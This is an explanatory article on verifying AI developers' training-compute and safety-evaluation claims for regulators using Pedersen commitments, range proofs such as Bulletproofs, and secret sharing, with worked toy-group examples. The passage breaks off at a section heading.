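# Verifying AI Developers' Compute and Evaluation Claims with Multiparty Computation and Pedersen Commitments

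## What regulators ask AI developers to declare, and what developers keep secret

AI regulators depend on two kinds of figures that usually only a model's developer can produce. The first is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The second is the result of a safety evaluation, which tests what the model can do or which requests it will carry out. Several laws use training compute to determine which models are subject to special duties, and several require developers to test their models or describe the risks they found. Developers keep the records behind both figures confidential. Cryptographic tools for such situations, chiefly commitment schemes and multiparty computation, let a party prove something about a secret number, or compute with it, without revealing it.

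Suppose a developer finishes a training run and makes two claims in a letter to a regulator. The first is that the run used 8 × 10^24 operations, below a legal threshold of 10^25. The second is that the finished model refused 990 of 1,000 requests for help with chemical weapons, in a test with a pass mark of 980. The regulator sees neither the data center's logs, which record what the chips did, nor the weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model. The letter may be accurate, or it may omit a second run whose operations belong in the same total, or report a test of a version that refuses more often than the one customers get. The regulator cannot tell which is true from the letter alone, and the developer has good commercial reasons not to share the material needed to check.

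### Thresholds, filings and who supplies the figures

The threshold in that example comes from the EU's AI Act. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once the cumulative compute used to train it exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and it is then classified as a model with systemic risk. If 10,000 chips each performed 10^15 operations a second without pause, they would reach that total in just under twelve days. The threshold was meant to capture the most advanced models of the time, according to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers. The number of operations serves as a proxy for capability, and the Commission can change the threshold as hardware and algorithms improve.

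Providers calculate their own compute. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the compute threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will, and must include the information necessary to demonstrate this. The article doesn't prescribe a form for that information, so a provider could in principle submit cryptographic evidence. The provider may also argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite its compute. A provider that stays below the threshold has nothing to notify, so its silence amounts to a claim that no large run took place, which is hard to check. If the Commission learns in some other way of a model it should have been notified about, it can designate the model itself.

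For evaluations, Article 53 of the Act requires providers to keep technical documentation that includes test results, and the Commission's AI Office can request it. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and to document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Here too, the developer runs the tests and writes them up, though the Commission has powers to check what it receives.

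California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. A model with 9 × 10^25 operations of initial training and 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning is therefore over the threshold, although neither stage exceeds it alone. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their risk assessments. For models that a company uses only internally, the summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and stay confidential, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The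 developer writes all of these documents and makes the initial decision about whether the act covers a model it has trained.

New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. From 1 January 2027, it will require developers of frontier models to file disclosures, publish detailed risk-management documents and report safety incidents (Davis Polk, 2026). The act originally had a compute threshold and a $100 million cost threshold, but the final version uses California's definition of a covered model instead, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are now companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that this is also California's test, and that New York's earlier text used compute.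 Accountants already audit revenue, but no comparable profession checks counts of training operations.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act that the governor signed in July 2026 as the first state law to require AI developers to retain an independent third party for a yearly audit. The audit duty and the duties on safety frameworks begin on 1 January 2028, a year after the disclosure and whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Lawyers at Wilson Sonsini note that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but may impose security and confidentiality protocols. The audit covers compliance with the law's safety framework requirements, and it is unclear whether an auditor would ever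 recount the operations used in training.

The federal measures of 2026 are voluntary, and their threshold is based on capability. A June executive order directed the Treasury, with two security agencies, to develop classified benchmarks of cyber capability for determining which models are "covered frontier models". Developers may choose to give the government up to 30 days of early access to such a model (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The White House finalized the testing framework in August but had not released it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Later in September, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a pact on internal controls and independent audits. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* presents the pact as a continuation of self-regulation. The six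 have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation requiring developers of frontier models to submit to outside testing.

John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that legislators are right to begin with compulsory disclosure, because detailed rules cannot keep pace with AI. This is a fair defense of the state laws, but a published framework only gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to. To recount the operations or rerun the test, they would need records that developers do not want to share.

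### What developers protect, and from whom

The first thing developers keep secret is a model's weights. Training a frontier model is very expensive, but copying its weights costs almost nothing, so a rival that obtained them would have the model without paying to train it. A hostile state that obtained them could also train away the model's refusals. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues give commercial advantage and safety as reasons for keeping models closed. They note that once a developer has released a model openly, it cannot verify how people use it and has no technical means of preventing dangerous uses.

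A rival that cannot copy a model could still reproduce the result if it knew the training data, the architecture (the design of the network), and the training methods and settings. The same information could let a state with plenty of chips but less experienced laboratories skip some of the trial and error. Training data is also sensitive because a full list of sources may invite claims from copyright holders.

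Customer records are also hard to disclose because the secrets in them partly belong to the customers. A hospital or law firm that sends documents to a model expects the developer to keep them private, and showing the logs to an inspector might break the developer's contracts or privacy law. A competitor could use the same logs as a client list, and a foreign intelligence service could learn which ministries and companies rely on the model, and for what. Data center logs raise the same problem even when they contain no customer text, because several tenants often share the machines.

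Developers also want to keep total compute secret, although the thresholds are based on it. Rivals can compare an exact figure with the model's public test scores to learn how efficiently the developer trains. They can also estimate fairly well what the run cost and, with figures for several models, guess the size and date of the next one. Governments can use the figure to gauge another country's industrial capacity. A regulator checking whether a model is over the 10^25 threshold needs only a yes or a no, and developers object mostly to the other information an exact figure reveals.

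Bluemke and colleagues call this the bundling problem. In their example, a customer who uses her driver's license to prove to a barman that she is old enough to drink must also show her name and address, because he would not trust a birth date cut out of the card. They also describe the copy problem, in which whoever receives information can pass it on, and the edit problem, in which whoever holds information can alter it before sending it.

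The laws above mostly deal with these problems by letting a few people see the secrets and binding them to confidentiality. The Commission must respect trade secrets when it publishes its list of models with systemic risk, and in Illinois the auditors will work under the developer's security protocols. Financial audits work the same way, and this may well be enough for many purposes. But every overseer becomes another party that knows the secrets and could misuse them, and it often knows more than anyone it oversees. Bluemke and colleagues call this the recursive oversight problem. For example, an auditor with two of the six companies as clients would hold the confidential material of both.

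### The cryptographic tools in plain words

As of December 2026, none of the laws above requires cryptographic evidence of a compute figure or a test score. Tools for producing such evidence do exist, and the idea behind each can be explained without mathematics.

A commitment is a published value that fixes a secret number or file without revealing it, and that its maker can open later. The developer in the example could publish a commitment to 8 × 10^24 on the day the run ended. To open it a year later, the developer would disclose the opening, which consists of the number and a random value mixed in at the start, and anyone could check that these match the commitment. A sound commitment is hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the secret, and binding, meaning that the developer cannot later open it to a different number. A Pedersen commitment has the form C = g^x h^r for a number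 x and a random r, and anyone can combine several of them into a commitment to the sum of their numbers without opening any.

Secret sharing splits a number into random-looking pieces so that only a large enough group of holders can recover it. To share the number 8 among three people, a dealer could hand out 37, 52 and 19 and tell them to add the pieces and keep only the last two digits. The sum is 108, which gives 8. Any two holders learn nothing about the number from their pieces, because the third piece could still make the result any number from 0 to 99. In other schemes, any two of the three holders can recover the number, which helps if one loses a piece or refuses to cooperate.

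Multiparty computation (MPC) is a protocol that lets several parties compute an agreed function of their secret inputs and learn only its output. If the developer had rented chips from three cloud companies, each company would know its own part of the run. The companies could jointly compute the sum, or just whether it exceeds 10^25, and pass the answer to the regulator without anyone seeing all three parts. The main overhead is communication. Bluemke and colleagues find that MPC needs less computation than homomorphic encryption, a method of calculating directly on encrypted data, but many more messages between the parties.

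A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The most important kind for thresholds is the range proof, which shows that a committed number lies between two stated bounds, here 0 and 10^25. A developer could attach a range proof to its commitment without ever opening it.

A trusted execution environment (TEE), or secure enclave, uses hardware for a similar purpose. It is a sealed part of a chip that runs known code on data its operator cannot read and signs a report of what it ran. An auditor could run a test on a developer's weights inside one. TEEs are usually much faster than the purely mathematical methods, but everyone involved must trust the chip's maker and the physical protection around the chip.

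All of these guarantees depend on how the participants behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from what it sees. A malicious party may deviate from the protocol, for example by sending false messages or stopping early. Protecting against malicious parties takes more computation and communication, but a scheme that is safe only among semi-honest parties offers little protection against a developer with a reason to cheat. Each protocol also has a collusion limit, the largest number of parties that can pool what they know without breaking a stated guarantee. In the example with three pieces, the limit is two, because three parties together could reconstruct the secret.

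### Four questions about any such scheme

A scheme can do one part of this job perfectly and another not at all, and calling the result "verified" can easily hide which parts were done. Bluemke and colleagues break the problem into parts, four of which apply directly to the developer's letter.

| Question | Term in Bluemke and colleagues | For the compute figure | For the test score |
|---|---|---|---|
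| Is the input hidden? | Input privacy | The regulator never sees the logs | The auditor never sees the weights |
| Is the arithmetic right? | Output verification | The total follows from the committed entries | The score is what the committed model earns on the agreed test |
| Is the input true? | Input verification | The entries match what the chips did | The committed model is the one that customers use |
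| What does the output reveal? | Output privacy | How closely the answer pins down the total | What the scores disclose about the model or the questions |

Cryptography can give very strong guarantees that a number stays hidden and that arithmetic on it is correct, but these don't establish that the number is true. If the chips performed 1.2 × 10^25 operations and the developer commits to 8 × 10^24, the commitment is still binding and the range proof still passes, because the proof covers only the committed number. A regulator also needs input authenticity, which is evidence that the committed number matches what actually happened.

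Digital signatures and the other tools that Bluemke and colleagues list for input verification only partly solve the problem. A signature shows who vouched for a piece of information and that nobody has altered it since. A barman can rely on a driver's license because a licensing office checked the birth date before issuing it. A training run has no such check unless an outsider, such as a chip maker or cloud company, can record the work and sign the record. Even then, the outsider may not have seen the whole run. Evaluations have the same gap. A proof can tie a score to a particular file of weights, but someone still has to establish that this file is the one in service and that the test was a good one.

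The output can reveal secrets even when every earlier step was sound. If only two cloud companies supplied the chips and both learned the total, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's. A single answer of "below 10^25" reveals little, but a regulator who can ask again with other thresholds can halve the remaining range each time, and after ten answers would know the total to within about 0.1% of 10^25. Bluemke and colleagues point to differential privacy, which adds a measured amount of noise to published statistics to limit what anyone can infer about a single entry. This works well for averages over many records, but less well for a single total that must be judged against a legal threshold.

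Their remaining part, flow governance, concerns who has the authority to change the arrangement. They compare it to a safe-deposit box with several keys, because the parties can set up MPC so that no computation on the secrets runs unless several of them take part. For the developer's letter, flow governance determines who may pick the threshold and how many times anyone may ask. If the regulator alone controls both, it can repeat the yes-or-no check with different thresholds to work out the number the developer wanted to keep secret.

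## How a Pedersen commitment fixes a number without showing it

The easiest way to fix a file without showing it is to publish its hash. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, usually 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Google researchers wanted to show that they had an efficient quantum circuit for breaking a common type of cryptography without revealing how to build it. They published the circuit's SHA-256 hash and a zero-knowledge proof that the hashed circuit does its main calculation correctly.

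This works for a circuit because nobody could guess the whole file, but a compute figure is much easier to guess. If it lies between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP and the developer states it to three significant figures, there are only 3,600 possible values, and a rival can hash them all and look for a match. Even nine significant figures give only 3.6 billion candidates, which a good graphics card can hash within seconds.

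The usual remedy is to hash the number together with a long random value, so that a rival would have to guess both. *Commitment Schemes for Multi-Party Computation* (Ionescu and Olimid, 2025) describes such hashes as common in sealed-bid auctions. The developer can open the hash later, but until then nobody can do arithmetic with it, such as combining three hashes into a hash of the total. Proving things about a hashed number is possible but slow. *Bulletproofs* (Bünz, Bootle and colleagues, 2018) reports that proving knowledge of the input behind one SHA-256 hash took 19 seconds on a laptop processor. Proving that a number in a Pedersen commitment lies in a 64-bit range took 0.03 seconds.

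### The construction and its two proofs

*Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992), presented at a 1991 conference, describes a way for people who hold pieces of a shared secret to check their pieces. Its commitment scheme, a variant of an earlier one, is now far better known than the original application.

A Pedersen commitment works in a group of prime order q. The group comes from two large primes, p and q, where q divides p − 1. Its members are the numbers from 1 to p − 1 that leave a remainder of 1 when raised to the power q and divided by p. There are exactly q of them, and multiplying any two and keeping the remainder after division by p gives another member. Because q is prime, every member except 1 is a generator, which means its powers run through the whole group before repeating. A generator's exponents therefore matter only modulo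 q.

Everyone agrees on two generators, g and h. To commit to a number x between 0 and q − 1, the developer draws r at random from the same range and publishes

C = g^x h^r.

Anyone who has the opening (x, r) can recompute C. The commitment's security depends on the discrete logarithm of h to the base g, written log_g h, which is the exponent a for which g^a = h. Raising g to a known power is quick even in a huge group, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the exponent from the result.

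The commitment C hides x because a random r makes C a uniformly random element of the group, whatever x is. As r runs from 0 to q − 1, h^r takes every value in the group exactly once, and for any given x, multiplying by g^x only reorders those values. So for every commitment and every number, exactly one r fits. Someone with unlimited computing power could list all q openings of a commitment and would know no more about x than before.

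For binding, suppose a developer finds two openings of one commitment, (x, r) and (x′, r′), with x different from x′. Then g^x h^r = g^x′ h^r′, and rearranging gives

g^(x − x′) = h^(r′ − r).

The two random values must differ, since otherwise the right side would be 1 and x would equal x′. Because q is prime, the developer can divide by r′ − r modulo q, with the result

log_g h = (x − x′) / (r′ − r) mod q.

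Anyone who can open a commitment to two different numbers can therefore compute the discrete logarithm of h. As long as computing that logarithm is infeasible, so is changing the number after committing to it.

Hiding is thus unconditional, but binding assumes limits on what people can compute. No scheme can make both unconditional, because if a commitment gives no information about x, openings to other numbers must exist, and enough computing power will find them.

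### Three developers and a group of eleven numbers

All of this can be worked through by hand in a small group with p = 23, q = 11, g = 2 and h = 3. Below, we replace every product with its remainder after division by 23 and every exponent with its remainder after division by 11.

| Exponent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 9 | 18 | 13 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
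| Power of 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 2 | 6 | 18 | 8 |

Three imaginary developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, have used 2, 3 and 4 units of compute, and draw the random values 5, 4 and 7.

| Developer | x | r | 2^x × 3^r | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 | 5 | 4 × 13 = 52 | 6 |
| Birch | 3 | 4 | 8 × 12 = 96 | 4 |
| Cedar | 4 | 7 | 16 × 2 = 32 | 9 |

A regulator who sees only 6, 4 and 9 can multiply them to get 216, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23. Multiplying powers adds their exponents, so this 9 is a commitment to the total 2 + 3 + 4 = 9, with the random value 5 + 4 + 7 = 16, which wraps around at 11 to become 5. To check this, 2^9 leaves 6 and 3^5 leaves 13 when divided by 23, and 6 × 13 = 78, which again leaves 9. Opening the total requires the sum of the three random values, which the developers can compute by splitting their inputs into shares.

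The total and its commitment are both 9 by coincidence. Cedar's commitment is also 9, although Cedar committed to 4. Perfect hiding means that the same group element can be a commitment to either number, depending on r.

Pedersen points out that a developer can also show that two commitments contain the same number without opening either. Suppose Alder commits to its figure of 2 in Brussels with r = 5 and in California with r = 9. The commitments are 6 and 3, and their quotient is 2. Alder reveals the difference between the random values, 5 − 9 = −4, which wraps around to 7. Both regulators can check that the quotient equals 3^7, which shows that the figures match, and neither learns the figure. A developer must never use the same r for two figures, because the random parts would cancel in the quotient and leave only a power of g. Anyone could then find the difference between the figures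 by guessing.

Groups used in practice have about 2^256 elements. Bünz and colleagues use secp256k1, the elliptic curve behind Bitcoin. Its elements are points on the curve that take up about 33 bytes each, but the algebra is the same. The best known attacks on such a group with ordinary computers take roughly 2^128 steps, over three trillion times the number of operations in a 10^26 FLOP training run.

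### The trapdoor, and how to choose h

In the toy group, the table shows that 3 = 2^8, so h = g^8 and the discrete logarithm is 8. Alder's commitment is 2^2 × 3^5, so its total exponent in base 2 is 2 + 8 × 5 = 42, which wraps around to 9. Any pair (x, r) with x + 8r = 9 modulo 11 will open it. The pair (5, 6) works because 5 + 48 = 53 also wraps around to 9, and 2^5 × 3^6 = 9 × 16 = 144, which leaves 6, the value of Alder's commitment. Alder can therefore commit to 2 units and later declare 5, or do the reverse, and every check will pass.

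Someone who knows that h = g^a can open the commitment to x′ instead of x by replacing r with r + (x − x′)/a. Cryptographers call such a secret exponent a trapdoor, and Ionescu and Olimid list the ability to open a commitment to any value as equivocability. The commitment itself doesn't reveal that an opening is false, but two people who receive different openings can detect the cheating by comparing them. If Alder opens the commitment as (2, 5) to one regulator and as (5, 6) to another, the two can recover the trapdoor by computing (2 − 5)/(6 − 5) = −3, which is 8 modulo 11.

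The trapdoor destroys the commitments' value as evidence, but it doesn't help anyone read other people's commitments, because hiding doesn't depend on it. A government that supplied h could keep the exponent for its own use, so the security of any audit depends partly on who chooses h and how.

Pedersen suggests that either a trusted center choose g and h or the participants choose them together through a coin-flipping protocol. Bünz and colleagues prefer to derive the generators by hashing a short public seed, which requires no trusted center. The hash must map the seed directly to a group element, because if someone hashed the seed to a number a and then computed g^a, everybody would know the exponent.

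In the toy group, one could choose h by hashing a published sentence to a number between 1 and 22 and squaring it modulo 23, since the squares modulo 23 are exactly the group's eleven members. If the hash were 7, the square would be 49, which leaves a remainder of 3, the h used above. (A result of 1 would be useless, so one would try the next hash.) This method produces h without anyone using the exponent 8. Anyone can find that exponent by trial in a group of eleven elements, but in a group of 2^256 elements it stays unknown. A regulator or a rival can repeat the calculation to confirm that h came from the published sentence.

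### A commitment to a negative number

Because exponents wrap around at 11, the number 10 behaves like −1 in the toy group. Suppose Birch files a separate commitment for a second data center, to 10 with r = 1. This commitment is 12 × 3 = 36, which is 13 modulo 23. Multiplying it into the earlier product gives 9 × 13 = 117, which is 2 modulo 23. The result opens correctly to a total of 8, although the total was 9 before the second data center was added.

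In a real group, a developer could subtract 10^24 operations from its total by committing to q − 10^24. Since the commitment is perfectly hiding, nobody could tell it from an honest one. Private cryptocurrencies face a similar problem. Christ, Baldimtsi and colleagues (2024) note in *SoK*, a survey of range proofs, that a sender who can commit to negative amounts can create coins out of nothing.

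Every committed figure therefore needs a range proof, and the range must be tiny compared with the group. A 64-bit range goes from 0 to about 1.8 × 10^19. If the unit is a billion operations, this covers runs of up to 1.8 × 10^28 FLOP, well above any threshold now in law. A total could wrap around only after some 2^192 entries.

The same tool can compare a hidden figure x with a threshold T. Given a commitment C to x, anyone can compute g^T / C, which is a commitment to T − x. If the developer proves that both x and T − x lie in the permitted range, then x lies between 0 and T. With a threshold of 5, Alder's new commitment is 9/6, which is 13 in this group. Alder can open it to 3 with r = 6, but in practice it would leave the commitment closed and attach a range proof. To show that a figure is strictly below a threshold, the regulator sets T one unit below that threshold.

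### Proving the range bit by bit

Most range proofs work with the binary digits of the number. Cedar's figure, 4, is 100 in binary. Cedar commits to each digit separately, from right to left, using the random values 6, 4 and 1. The commitments are 3^6 = 16 for the first zero, 3^4 = 12 for the second zero and 2 × 3 = 6 for the one.

The verifier now multiplies the digit commitments together, first raising them to the powers 1, 2 and 4 to give each digit its weight in the number. The product 16 × 12^2 × 6^4 leaves 9, Cedar's original commitment. The random values also match, because Cedar picked them so that 6 + 2 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 18, which wraps around to the original 7.

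This shows that the pieces add up, but Cedar could still have hidden a −1 in one of the places, so it must also prove that each piece is 0 or 1. If a commitment B contains 0, then B is a power of h alone. If it contains 1, then B/g is a power of h alone. Cedar has to show that it knows the exponent of h for either B or B/g, without revealing which.

A prover can use a standard protocol to show that it knows an exponent r with D = h^r. The prover picks a random k and sends A = h^k. The verifier replies with a random challenge e. The prover answers with z = k + e·r, and the verifier checks that h^z = A·D^e. Because the random k masks r, z reveals nothing about r. A prover who doesn't know r can pass only by guessing e in advance, choosing z, and sending A = h^z / D^e.

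The either-or proof uses this loophole. Cedar fakes the false case with a challenge it chooses, and proves the true case honestly. The verifier sends a single challenge, and the challenges in the two cases must add up to it, so Cedar can choose one of them freely but not both.

For the commitment 6, the case "it contains 0" is false. Cedar fakes it with challenge 5 and answer 2, which gives A = 9 / 6^5 = 16. For the case "it contains 1", the element is 6/2 = 3, and Cedar picks k = 4 and sends A = 12. The verifier sends 8, so the true case gets the challenge 8 − 5 = 3 and the answer 4 + 3 × 1 = 7. Both checks pass, because 3^2 and 16 × 6^5 both leave a remainder of 9, and 3^7 and 12 × 3^3 both leave a remainder of 2. The verifier can't tell which case Cedar faked. If the commitment had contained 2, Cedar would have had to fake both cases, and the chance of passing would have been 1 in 11,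 or about 1 in 2^256 in a group of the size used in practice.

A developer filing a document can't wait for a live challenge, so it computes the challenge itself by hashing everything sent so far. This technique, called the Fiat-Shamir method, is easy to get wrong. Bünz and colleagues warn that the hash must also cover the statement being proved, including the commitment, because otherwise a dishonest developer can prove false statements. An earlier version of their paper had a critical flaw in its description of the method, which Jim Miller pointed out, and they now recommend using an established software library for this step. An auditor should examine the software as well as the mathematics, since a faulty verifier will accept a false proof without warning.

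### Bulletproofs

Proofs that treat each digit separately grow in proportion to the number of digits. Bünz and colleagues put an optimized 64-bit proof of this kind at 3.8 kilobytes. A proof using their own method, Bulletproofs, takes 675 bytes.

It starts from a vector commitment, which fixes a whole list of numbers in one group element:

C = h^r · g_1^x_1 · g_2^x_2 · … · g_n^x_n.

Each place in the list has its own generator, and nobody may know a relation between any of the generators. The prover puts all 64 digits into one such commitment, together with a second list that contains each digit minus one. The digits are valid if the product of each digit and its matching entry in the second list is zero, since b(b − 1) = 0 only when b is 0 or 1. In addition to these 64 products, the prover must show that each entry in the second list equals its digit minus one and that the weighted digits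 add up to the committed number, which brings the total to 129 conditions.

The verifier's random challenges merge the conditions into a single equation about the inner product of two lists, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. If even one condition fails, the merged equation fails too, except with negligible probability. The prover then masks the lists with random numbers.

The lists are still 64 entries long, so the prover saves space by not sending them. In each round, it folds one half of each list onto the other half, using a random weight from the verifier, and sends two group elements that let the verifier follow the change. Each round halves the length, so six rounds reduce it from 64 to 1. The complete proof has 16 group elements and 5 numbers. Doubling the length of the lists adds one round, or about 64 bytes.

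This makes it cheap to cover many figures at once, as the measurements by Bünz and colleagues on a single thread of a laptop processor show:

| What the proof covers | Size | Time to prove | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 32-bit number | 610 bytes | 0.015 s | 0.002 s |
| One 64-bit number | 675 bytes | 0.029 s | 0.004 s |
| 64 numbers of 64 bits | 1,060 bytes | 1.6 s | 0.11 s |
| 512 numbers of 64 bits | 1,253 bytes | 12.2 s | 0.76 s |

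Several companies can also produce a joint proof without showing each other their figures, but the protocol for this is secure only if they are semi-honest.

Christ and colleagues list a general-purpose system, Groth16, with smaller proofs of 192 bytes. But Groth16 needs a trusted setup, in which somebody generates secret randomness that no prover may learn. That would bring back the trapdoor problem that hashing a seed had solved. The smaller size matters on a blockchain, where thousands of computers store every proof, but a regulator that receives a few filings a year has little reason to accept a new trapdoor to save 500 bytes.

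### Weighted sums and long records

Raising a commitment to a public power w multiplies both the committed number and its random value by w. The regulator can therefore combine commitments into a commitment to any weighted sum of the figures, as long as the weights are public. Pedersen shows the same for shared secrets. If Alder's chips do twice as much work per unit as Birch's, the regulator squares Alder's commitment and multiplies the result by Birch's. This gives 6^2 × 4, which leaves 6. The new commitment opens to 2 × 2 + 3 = 7 with the random value 2 × 5 + 4 = 14, or 3 after wrapping around. Similarly, a developer could commit to the hours each type of chip ran, and the regulator could weight those hours by the chips' published speeds.

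A weighted sum is harder to prove when the weights are secret. If a developer hides both the chip-hours and the share of peak speed that its chips reached, the total depends on products of hidden numbers. Multiplying commitments only adds the numbers inside them, so the developer has to prove each product in zero knowledge. Bulletproofs can also do this, but the computation required grows with the number of multiplications.

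A 90-day training run with one reading an hour produces 2,160 numbers, and a developer can fix them all with a single 33-byte vector commitment. Multiplying the commitments to two such records gives a commitment to their hour-by-hour sums. But to show an auditor a single hour, the developer must either reveal the whole list or construct a special proof for that entry.

Separate commitments to each hour take up about 71 kilobytes, but the developer can open any one of them alone, and a single range proof can cover them all. Extrapolation from the figures of Bünz and colleagues suggests that a proof for 4,096 readings, the next power of two, would take up about 1.4 kilobytes and take about a minute and a half on the same laptop. A regulator can easily store 71 kilobytes, so separate commitments seem the better choice unless the readings are far more frequent.

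### What a quantum computer would change

A large quantum computer could find log_g h with Shor's algorithm, which computes discrete logarithms quickly. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* estimates that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits could do this for secp256k1 in about 20 minutes. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, call this a roughly 20-fold reduction in the number of qubits. Google's current processor, Willow, has 105 qubits, according to Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*.

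The estimates are falling, however, and an attack on h doesn't have to be fast. A thief who wants to divert a Bitcoin payment has minutes to find the key, but h stays the same for years, and one successful calculation gives a trapdoor that works on an ordinary computer from then on. The Google paper calls attacks on fixed public parameters "on-setup" attacks and describes them as especially insidious. Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026), in *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*, estimate that a slower machine, built from trapped ions, could do the calculation in 26 days with only 19,397 physical qubits and a 63% chance of success, which would be fast enough to break a national audit scheme.

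A sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break binding but not hiding. A compute figure committed today will stay secret whatever computers people build, because its commitment fits every possible number equally well. Openings and range proofs that a regulator checked before such a machine existed would remain good evidence, if their dates are certain. Commitments that are still unopened would be at risk. Bünz and colleagues describe a cheat who commits to a number now and plans to open the commitment to an arbitrary value once quantum computers are available. The risk looks small for a figure that the developer will open within a year, but it is harder to dismiss for training records that a court may want to see in 2040. Google aims to move to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2029.

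One defense is to publish g^r next to C. This fixes r, and therefore x, so no computer can open the commitment to anything else. Alder would publish 2^5 = 9, and only r = 5 would fit. But hiding then depends on the discrete logarithm being hard to compute, and a quantum computer could work out r and then read the figure. Older proofs about the commitment are still not quantum-resistant, so the developer would need to replace them. A developer that cares more about secrecy can instead file a hash of the opening combined with a fresh random value on the same day as the commitment. Shor's algorithm doesn't work on hash functions, so the hash will show which opening is the original when the developer opens the commitment.

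Hashes can replace range proofs in special cases. In a hash chain, the commitment to x is the result of hashing a random value x times. To prove that x is at least 6 when it is 9, the prover reveals the result after three rounds, and the verifier hashes it six more times and checks that the result matches the commitment. Practical versions split large numbers into digits and need only a few hundred bytes. But Christ and colleagues note that these proofs are sound only if a trusted issuer made the commitment properly. For training compute, the issuer could be a cloud company. These commitments also can't be added together.

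Lattice-based commitments come closest to a full replacement. In the version Christ and colleagues describe, the public parameters are two random matrices, A and B, and the commitment to a list of bits x is A·x + B·r modulo a prime, where r is a list of random bits. To open it in two ways, someone would have to find a list of small numbers, not all zero, that the matrices turn into zero, which researchers believe is hard even for a quantum computer. The range proofs are larger, at 5.9 kilobytes for a 32-bit number in one scheme and 93 kilobytes for a 64-bit number in another, but a regulator could easily store them.

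The main difficulty with these commitments is addition. They add up only approximately, because the sum of two lists of bits can contain a 2, which makes it an invalid opening. As of 2024, nobody had built a lattice-based range proof that several provers could produce together.

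## How several parties compute a total without showing their inputs

Alder, Birch and Cedar need their combined total and the sum of their random values to open the commitment to that total. Secret sharing lets them compute both without revealing their individual figures.

### Additive shares and Shamir shares

Suppose three organizations each run a server for the audit, and all arithmetic is again modulo 11. To split its figure, 2, Alder draws two shares at random, 7 and 9, and picks the third, 8, so that the shares sum to 24, which is 2 modulo 11. Birch and Cedar split their figures, 3 and 4, in the same way. Each developer then sends one share to each server over a private channel.

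| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Sum modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 7 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| Birch | 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Cedar | 10 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Server's sum | 7 | 6 | 7 | 9 |

Each server adds up its own column and publishes only the sum. The three sums, 7, 6 and 7, add up to 20, which is 9 modulo 11. This is the correct total, because adding the columns first gives the same result as adding the rows first. The servers don't have to exchange messages before they publish.

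As in the earlier example with three pieces, the inputs stay hidden even if two of the servers collude. The published sums don't change this, because they reveal nothing about the inputs beyond the total. But if one server breaks down or refuses to publish its sum, the other two can't recover the total.

Shamir sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979, gives up some secrecy for reliability. To share x so that any two of three servers can recover it, a developer picks a random number c and gives server i the value x + c·i, modulo 11. Alder picks c = 3, so its shares are 5, 8 and 0. Birch picks c = 5, so its shares are 8, 2 and 7. Cedar picks c = 1, so its shares are 5, 6 and 7. Each server adds the three shares it receives, and the sums are 7, 5 and 3. Modulo 11, these sums lie on a straight line whose value at zero is the total, and any two of them are enough to find it. Servers 1 and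 2 compute 2 × 7 − 5 = 9, and servers 2 and 3 compute 3 × 5 − 2 × 3 = 9.

A single share reveals nothing about x, because every possible value of x is consistent with that share for some c. For a higher threshold t, the developer uses a random polynomial of degree t − 1 whose value at zero is x. Any t shares then determine the polynomial, while t − 1 shares reveal nothing about x. In the example, the audit can now be completed even if one server is lost, but the collusion limit has dropped from two to one.

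### From a sum to a yes-or-no answer

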